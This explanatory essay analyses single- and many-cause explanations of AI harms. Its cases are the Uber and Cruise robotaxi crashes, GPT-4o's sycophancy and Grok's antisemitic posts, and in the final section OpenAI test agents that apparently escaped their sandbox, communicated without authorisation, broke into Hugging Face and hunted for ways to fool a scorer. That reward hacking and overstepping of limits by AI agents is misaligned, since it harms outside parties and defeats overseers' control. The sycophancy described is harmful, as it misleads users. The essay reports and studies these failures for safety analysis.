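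Vredenburgh's suggestion is easier to put into practice. Central banks run stress tests to estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, and she wants similar tests of society's vulnerability to AI. If a government rehearsed the same blackout every year, and hospitals and phone networks kept recovering as quickly while AI spread through them, that would be evidence against accumulation. If Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism is right, governments should become less responsive as a smaller share of their revenue comes from people's work, which could also be checked.

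Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include only feedback that makes things worse, and that the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance only brings more of it. Christiano addresses the objection explicitly. In his slow scenario, voters demand reform and some countries do slow down, but the reformers do not know what to change and the countries lose out to rivals. Jedlička's main point still stands. People organised against earlier technologies, sometimes successfully, and a forecast should explain why they would fail this time. He also thinks some of the most serious disruptions may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, and not only from the AI itself.

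### Looking for a hidden dominant cause

All these catastrophes require capable AI in wide use, so they are unlikely without it. But to pass the dominance test, capable AI must also keep catastrophe likely when everything else varies, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Bales claims that it does. In their models, catastrophe also requires several harms to outpace society's response, so these are many-cause explanations. If someone asks why one society with advanced AI collapsed and another did not, capable AI is part of what Mackie called the causal field, the background that both share.

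Gradual disempowerment is closer to a single-cause explanation. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues expect it to follow from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives". If so, AI that outperforms people and the incentive to use it would together make the outcome likely, whichever institution changed first. Later writers have made the account even more like a chain. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because people form their values through it. A distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to bad economic regulation, and bad regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. Chin labels gradual loss of control non-linear, but draws a path from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. Both versions are easier to check than the original account, but they omit much of the interaction that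 was supposed to distinguish that account.

Competition is a stronger candidate in Critch's model. It passes the test if he is right that competition would weaken oversight no matter who built the AI. In Christiano's model, the candidate is failed intent alignment, which he assumes from the start. Removing it would prevent both of his scenarios, but in the slow one, misaligned AI does its damage only because institutions reward measurable results and rivals take advantage of anyone who holds back.

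### If change is fast

Gradual disempowerment and accumulative risk both take time. If AI became overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it might, it could take over before governments had stopped depending on their citizens or household devices had become weapons. Christiano accepts that if the change were fast enough, his expectations would look more like the usual story of a sudden takeover. He thinks the basic problems would be the same but would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. The argument about training would then still apply, but the account of a whole society slowly losing control would not.

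Critch's model holds up better, because he wrote fast versions of it. In one, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency win over the public with free houses, and start covering the Earth with factories at the beginning of their second year. In another, two countries each promise all-out retaliation against any attack and use AI to detect one. A detector malfunctions, a machine or a misinformed officer orders retaliation, and the war kills everyone. A more reliable detector would help, but Critch argues that the policy of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause. This catastrophe needs both the fault and the policy, but it does not require a series of smaller harms to weaken society first, so a many-cause explanation does not depend on slow accumulation.

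Bales's model is conditional, so a sudden change would make it irrelevant but would not refute it. He adds that his assumptions might matter even if they held only briefly. A few years of unrest, disinformation and concentrated power could come before a much faster change, and an AI that then tried to take over would need less ability to succeed.

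## Two self-driving car accidents: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, so nobody can check explanations of one against a real case. But self-driving cars have killed and injured people, and they record, to a fraction of a second, what their software detected and did. Two American accidents, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, left enough evidence to test each suspected cause separately.

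### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Experimental software installed by Uber was driving the car, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to Insurance Journal (2019), it was the first American death involving a self-driving vehicle.

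The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
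| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

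The software detected Herzberg in good time but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It used an object's past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane, to predict the object's path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no direction of travel. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing a road away from a crosswalk among the software's goals for pedestrians, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do this.

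The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms could cause unnecessary hard braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no warning that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

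Removing the delay alone would only have sounded the alert a second sooner, because the collision was already unavoidable within the software's braking limits when the delay began. Uber would also have had to let the car brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. Even then, a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph, because the software limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives a little over 20 mph, a speed pedestrians are much more likely to survive.

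The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found that a standard Volvo could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or slow down a great deal before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to make the two systems compatible.

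The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last long glance lasted from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator had completed the same route 73 times, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails.

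Uber had done little to guard against this. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Supervisors rarely watched video from the cameras facing the operators, though between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test automated cars with a person inside.

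### One probable cause

An NTSB report ends by naming a "probable cause" and then listing contributing factors. In the Uber report, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The last factors listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

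This format makes a many-cause explanation look like a single-chain one. The NTSB did not explain why it ranked the operator's distraction above Uber's decisions, and its recommendations suggest different priorities. Two of the six went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. None was about disciplining operators. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place", which is hard to reconcile with an explanation centred on what one person did that night.

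Journalists interpreted the findings differently. METRO Magazine emphasised Uber's safety culture, while Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* described the pedestrian, the operator, the car's owner and the regulators as "probable causes". The second article misreports the format of the findings but is arguably closer to the evidence.

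The criminal case narrowed the explanation further, to the operator's conduct. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court had to decide what one defendant had done, so it had no reason to work out how much each of Uber's decisions had contributed.

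*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) explains that safety-critical industries usually keep accident investigation separate from assigning blame, partly so that staff will speak openly. It also cites a study of "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. The term only partly fits the Uber operator. She chose to watch a show despite a rule against it, but she had no say in whether the Volvo's automatic braking was enabled or whether a colleague sat beside her.

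### Eight analyses of the same crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Uber crash to help choose one for a proposed British body that would investigate road accidents. The methods included AcciMap and STAMP, which analysts had already compared using the Grayrigg derailment.

| Method | What the analysis brought out |
|---|---|
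| AcciMap | 19 people, organisations and other "actors", and 39 decisions, actions and events, from missing international standards down to the phone |
| STAMP | Failures at every level, mainly of control rather than feedback |
| HFACS, a classification based on the Swiss cheese model | Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour, and too many tasks for one operator |
| Fault tree | Three conditions that were all necessary: where Herzberg crossed, the disabled braking and the operator's late reaction |
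| Bow-tie, which pairs threats with defences | Six threats, with no defence that worked |
| EAST, which maps networks | Faults in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 participants |
| FRAM, which studies variation in normal work | 7 of 13 functions not performed as safe operation required |
| STEP | A timeline of each participant's actions |

Stanton and colleagues recommended AcciMap. They scored the methods partly against principles set out by Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and they acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on those principles is unsurprising. They also conclude that collisions never come from a single point of failure, but they had assumed this from the start, because one of Rasmussen's principles is that accidents have multiple contributing factors. The fault tree comes closest to stating how the causes combined, but its three necessary conditions would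 fit a chain with one dominant cause equally well.

The study came out before the NTSB's final report, so its analysts relied on a short preliminary report and news stories. They believed the road was unlit, but the NTSB found that street lighting would have let an attentive operator see Herzberg. All eight analyses left out the discarded tracking history and the one-second delay. Those omissions affected the explanation more than the choice of method did, because an investigator who did not know about the tracking fault could not have recommended fixing it.

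### The Cruise accident

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its accident, and the firm's published report came with a separate technical analysis. Koopman (2024) combined the two into a detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. While she was in front of the robotaxi, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in front of the Nissan, whose driver hit her at 21.7 mph and fled.

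The collision sent her into the robotaxi's lane. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that would meet, but it did not account for collisions between other road users. It then lost track of her. If the robotaxi had braked as soon as she entered its lane, it would have stopped in time, but the software took about half a second to react. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

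The software had misread this frontal collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a side impact. The car requested help from remote staff but did not wait for an answer. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the woman 20 feet, until a spinning wheel made the software stop the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

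The technical analysts found no hardware or software fault. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the parts worked as designed, but the design was inadequate. Quinn Emanuel stressed that the accident would not have happened "but for" the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but objects that a self-driving car must be able to cope with other people's mistakes. The law firm's statement also covers only half of the dominance test, because it leaves out how likely the Nissan's collision was to lead to a dragging.

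*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes what Cruise did next. By 3:45 the following morning, at least 100 employees had received a message about the dragging. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began. State officials got the full video, but Cruise did not point out the dragging and the officials apparently missed it, perhaps because of a poor internet connection. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and many of its leaders, including the chief executive, soon left.

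Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's dispute with regulators on poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. That is a good explanation of why Cruise lost its permits, but none of this behaviour injured the woman. It did put other people at risk, because Cruise kept its robotaxis on the road until the suspension, and regulators who did not know about the dragging could not ask whether it might happen again.

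### Applying the dominance test

Any one of several changes would probably have saved Herzberg, including having an attentive operator. Leaving the Volvo's emergency braking on is the strongest candidate, because it would have worked even with the operator distracted and Uber's software failing to identify her correctly. Better software might also have been enough. In a simulation run by Uber, its September 2018 software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was testing its own product, but the new version addressed the faults that the NTSB had found.

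A many-cause explanation is better for the crash itself, because none of these causes made a death likely on its own. Earlier in the same trip, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. The software was a constant danger to people crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators who were paying attention could take over. The Volvo's braking mattered only when both the software and the operator failed.

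Uber's safety management better explains why such a crash happened at all. It was a common cause of several missing safeguards: the second crew member, the checks on operators and the emergency braking. Without them, another distracted operator would probably have hit a pedestrian eventually. Competent managers would probably have kept at least one of them. But "safety culture" is a very broad label. The NTSB's evidence that Uber's was poor included skipped drug tests, although it found that drugs had not impaired the operator. A narrower and more useful explanation is Uber's practice of removing safeguards without making sure that the remaining ones worked. Changing that practice would have done more to prevent similar crashes than replacing one operator.

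In the Cruise accident, the robotaxi hit a woman and then dragged her, and the two injuries have different explanations. Neither would have happened without the Nissan's collision. The robotaxi might still have avoided hitting her if it had slowed down for her in the crosswalk or braked sooner. The dragging comes much closer to having a single-chain explanation. Cruise had programmed the car to move after an apparent side impact without waiting for a person to check. That rule endangered any trapped pedestrian the software missed, whoever had caused the first collision. If the car had stayed still until remote staff had looked, it would not have dragged her, even with every other error unchanged. Requiring that check is also the change most likely to prevent similar draggings, though it would not prevent the first impact.

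The Cruise accident makes the case for state oversight weaker than it looked after Tempe. The NTSB wanted Arizona to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests, and discussed California as a state that already did so. Cruise had California's permission to operate without a driver. A review can still help if it covers the right hazard, but Cruise's staff called the first collision an "insane hypothetical" even after it had happened.

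### Investigation and reporting since

When Herzberg died, NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require them. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, with a one-day deadline for the most serious, which it extended to five days in 2025. Cruise violated the 2021 order by filing incomplete reports. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report. Prosecutors charged Cruise over its reporting rather than its car's behavior. After the Uber crash, they had charged only the operator.

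Investigation has changed less than reporting. The NTSB conducted a full public inquiry into the Tempe accident, but for the Cruise accident Koopman had to work from documents that the company had commissioned and partly blacked out, and whose authors had excluded safety engineering from their scope. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by providing for inspectors who can investigate incidents involving self-driving cars to reduce future harm, not to establish blame or liability.

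## Two chatbot failures of 2025: GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts

When a chatbot fails, its developer usually still has the program and the messages people sent it, and so can remove one suspected cause, run the program again and count how often the failure recurs. Nobody could repeat the Tempe crash with the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Two companies had reason to run tests like this on their chatbots in 2025. OpenAI said that several changes had combined to make ChatGPT flatter its users, while Elon Musk's company xAI blamed one faulty update for Grok's praise of Hitler.

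### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model praise users' ideas, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

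On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The Decoder (2025) cites the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who suggested that prompts could not easily fix sycophancy that a model had learned in training. But OpenAI said that its new prompt had reduced much of the harm.

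In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that account "relatively thin" but compared the one that followed on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve ChatGPT's use of memory (what it retains about a user) and of more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting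 sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Changes that are harmless on their own can combine like this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer three points below an honest one. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering answer by two points, the honest answer still scores higher. The same would be true of a second two-point change on its own, but with both changes in place the flattering answer scores one point higher.

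OpenAI then explained why it had not caught the problem. Its offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

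*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a clearer warning. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one known as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, although building one was feasible, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

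OpenAI's account gives many causes but understates one connection between them. Users' approval was part of the training reward, the A/B test measured it, and it persuaded managers to launch. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well at every stage, so the test was a poor check on the training. Reliance on users' approval was therefore a common cause, and it is a better candidate for the dominant cause than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Even without that signal, choosing the most popular of many candidate models could have favoured one that flattered users.

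Other people soon reduced the explanation to a single cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the "culprit" was giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead novices, says OpenAI blamed the new thumbs signal, and the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it blamed user feedback. Lombrozo's experiments give reason to expect this simplification, although OpenAI's first account had also named only feedback.

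None of these explanations shows why GG, the March version that OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. The April changes can only explain why HH was worse than GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that continued through the spring and summer.

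### What xAI blamed for Grok's posts

Grok answers questions from users of X, the social network that xAI owns. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation xAI published three days later. The company said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that ran before the language model had added outdated instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. It called this update the root cause and said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

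To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. The company identified three instructions as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put engagement above its other values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already had, including hate speech.

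This is a single-chain explanation, and the experiments make it more credible than a guess based on timing. But xAI published no figures, so readers cannot tell how many posts the company reran, how often Grok still misbehaved with each line removed, or whether any one line was enough on its own. If the three lines caused the misbehavior only in combination, the root cause itself needs a many-cause explanation, though a small one.

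Some of the evidence does not fit. Daily Dot reports that users found strange Grok posts from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. A possible reason, given by Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, is that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder reports that xAI brought back a version of that instruction on 15 July, so xAI evidently did not think it was to blame. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting from users. An instruction to match the tone of a post does not explain those well, though the line about giving offence might have contributed.

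The statement also does not explain why the model responded this way so readily. Developers shape a model's values in training, before it receives any system prompt. According to CBS News, xAI told the people who rated Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". That might have made the model more likely to give offence, but nobody has shown that it did. There is also some evidence for xAI's view. The company sells businesses a version of Grok without the public bot's editorial instructions, and The Decoder reports that this version gave much more neutral answers to political questions, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. However, neutral answers to survey questions do not show how a model would behave in a thread full of extremists.

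A week after the posts, xAI disclosed two more problems with its new model, Grok 4. Willison reports that when users asked for its surname, the model could answer "MechaHitler", because it had no surname, searched the internet for one and found the meme. When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to match it. xAI changed the prompts again. Deleting the three lines had removed only one of several causes of bad answers.

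xAI said that it normally tests both the language model and the complete bot, including how the bot responds to different kinds of X users. It did not explain how the update had got past those tests, or who had approved it. Another safeguard seems to have been missing too. On the evening of 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok's official account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". If an effective filter had been in place that morning, the bad instructions might have done little harm.

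Two earlier incidents point to weak control over Grok's instructions. In February, according to Fortune (2025), Grok blocked claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee. In May, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review to change the prompt, and promised new safeguards. Less than two months later, harmful instructions reached users again. The instructions were different each time, so a better explanation of the pattern is that xAI let changes through without adequate checks. But this explains only why bad instructions kept reaching users, and a different model might have responded to them less badly.

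### Rerunning a failure with one factor removed

An ablation directly tests whether the outcome becomes unlikely without the suspected cause, which is one half of the dominance test. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so the developer has to compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the cause over many runs. For the other half, the developer has to keep the suspected cause and vary everything else, such as the posts, the rest of the prompt and the language model.

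xAI's explanation compares Grok before and after an update, with the same model throughout. The model could not show up as the difference, because it was part of Mackie's causal field. Saying that the update was independent of the model is therefore not enough to clear the model. To find out whether it contributed, someone would have to give the same instructions and posts to another model. The invented rates below show what they might find.

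| Share of replies containing hate speech (invented) | With the three lines | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | 5% | 0.01% |
| Another company's model | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Here, removing the lines makes hate speech 500 times rarer, and changing the model while keeping the lines makes it 50 times rarer. An investigator who only deleted lines would miss the effect of changing the model.

An ablation is easy when the possible cause is a line of text, but for a reward signal the developer may have to train the model again. OpenAI named three changes, so testing every combination would take eight versions of the model, and it said there were other changes too. But the company already had many candidate updates trained in slightly different ways. If it had kept them, it could have run a new sycophancy test on each and looked for a pattern. Its public accounts report no such comparison.

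| | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tested | The restored version, which lacked all the April changes at once | The effect of individual instructions, by ablation |
| What it only asserted | That the changes did harm in combination, by weakening the main reward signal | That the fault was independent of the language model |
| What outsiders could check | How the update behaved while it was public | The dates of the posts, and the effect of the published lines on other models |

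Outsiders could test xAI's explanation more easily than OpenAI's, because anyone can paste three lines into a prompt. But they didn't have the rest of the code that assembled Grok's input that day. Rerunning saved posts also doesn't reproduce users' reactions. As Grok's replies spread, more users tried to provoke it, and xAI cited "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off.

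Organisational causes are even harder to test by rerunning events. Nobody can rerun the week before OpenAI's launch with the tone team holding a veto. Investigators who trust only ablations will therefore tend to blame prompts and reward signals, which they can remove, and neglect managers' decisions. This is another form of the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" problem in accident manuals.

### Later research on sycophancy

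Later experiments have tested the idea that users' preferences make models sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Such models first learn to predict text, then learn from examples of good answers, and then from people's preferences between answers. On a test of social sycophancy, such as accepting a user's doubtful assumptions, scores rose from 41–53% after the first stage to 75–84% after the second. Across three tests of each model, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after the second stage came after preference training, when one model was trained on tasks with checkable answers.

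Part of GPT-4o's sycophancy may therefore have come from earlier training, which would help explain why GG had the problem too. But the study does not refute OpenAI's account of what made HH worse, because its three models learned from fixed sets of preferences, and none had a thumbs signal from the public competing with a main reward signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, proves that stronger training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those that score highly. Whether they are depends on both the reward and the model's earlier habits, so results could differ.

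*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested several possible causes of flattery separately. It counted only inappropriate agreement, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In three sets of human preferences, people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and this preference was often strongest where agreement was justified. A small model trained with scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that played those values down. The largest effect came from giving models a profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

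That last experiment is an ablation, because each model answered the same questions with and without the profile. It gives OpenAI a reason to look again at memory. The company had said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. But the profiles described invented people, so the result does not show how much memory contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

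OpenAI may still have to disclose more. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served the company with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, covering its records on sycophancy. If OpenAI ever measured the April changes one at a time, those records should include the results.

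## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set the agents a series of hacking puzzles, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to pass, though nobody had told them to. The breach is the closest real counterpart to the invented case of an agent that deleted a company's database. The agents had learned in training to get high scores by unintended routes, as in the scoring version of that story. Several safeguards were also missing or failed, and nobody acted on a warning, as in the coincidence version.

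### From May to July

The puzzles came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each puzzle gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but it let the agents install software from a shared service inside its research network. About 95% of the agents in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The company had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

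The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training lacks a file it needs and leaves a note in the shared service asking other agents for it |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission. Around this time, a team at OpenAI notices the messages and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator control of the shared service. A security alert follows, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
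| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI investigates, blocks the route to administrator control, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, then break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
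| 19–21 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own network and set off an alert. OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the breach and says so publicly |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The attacking agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in a blog post quoted by Scientific American that it had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

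### What the agents were after

METR's investigators found that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Early reports had described an attempt to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) explained that the models had decided the easiest way to score well was to hack into Hugging Face, which held a set of answers to the test. But METR found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check.

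OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI program produced these counts and METR had no time to check them closely, so the exact numbers may be wrong, but the gap between the two main motives is large.

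The attack therefore depended on the agents' belief that someone might check their methods. Without that belief, most of them would probably have submitted the flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have had inflated test scores but no break-in, and might not have noticed anything wrong.

### Removing one factor at a time

OpenAI's shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), lists four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the breach: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI also says that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests, the shared software had unknown flaws, and staff had not escalated early warnings properly.

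The table gives a judgement about what would have happened if OpenAI had removed each factor and left the others in place.

| Factor removed | Would the breach still have happened? |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Very unlikely |
| Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks | Unlikely in July, but something similar could have happened later |
| Unauthorised communication | Unlikely on this scale |
| Adopting one another's goals | Probably, with fewer agents |
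| Missing safeguards | Unlikely, provided that staff acted on any alarm |
| Flaws in the shared software | Yes, if OpenAI fixed only the flaws it knew about |
| Failure to escalate warnings | No, if escalation had led OpenAI to stop the tests |

Nearly all the agents in METR's sample were looking for a way to cheat, so agents that did not cheat would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. But reward hacking passes only half of the dominance test. OpenAI says it occurs in all current frontier models, and it is usually no worse than looking up an answer on a public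 website.

The best evidence about persistence is which tasks the agents discussed on the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board.

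Some of the unsolved tasks may have been hard but not impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models failed. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI's scoring would have accepted a flag that an agent obtained another way.

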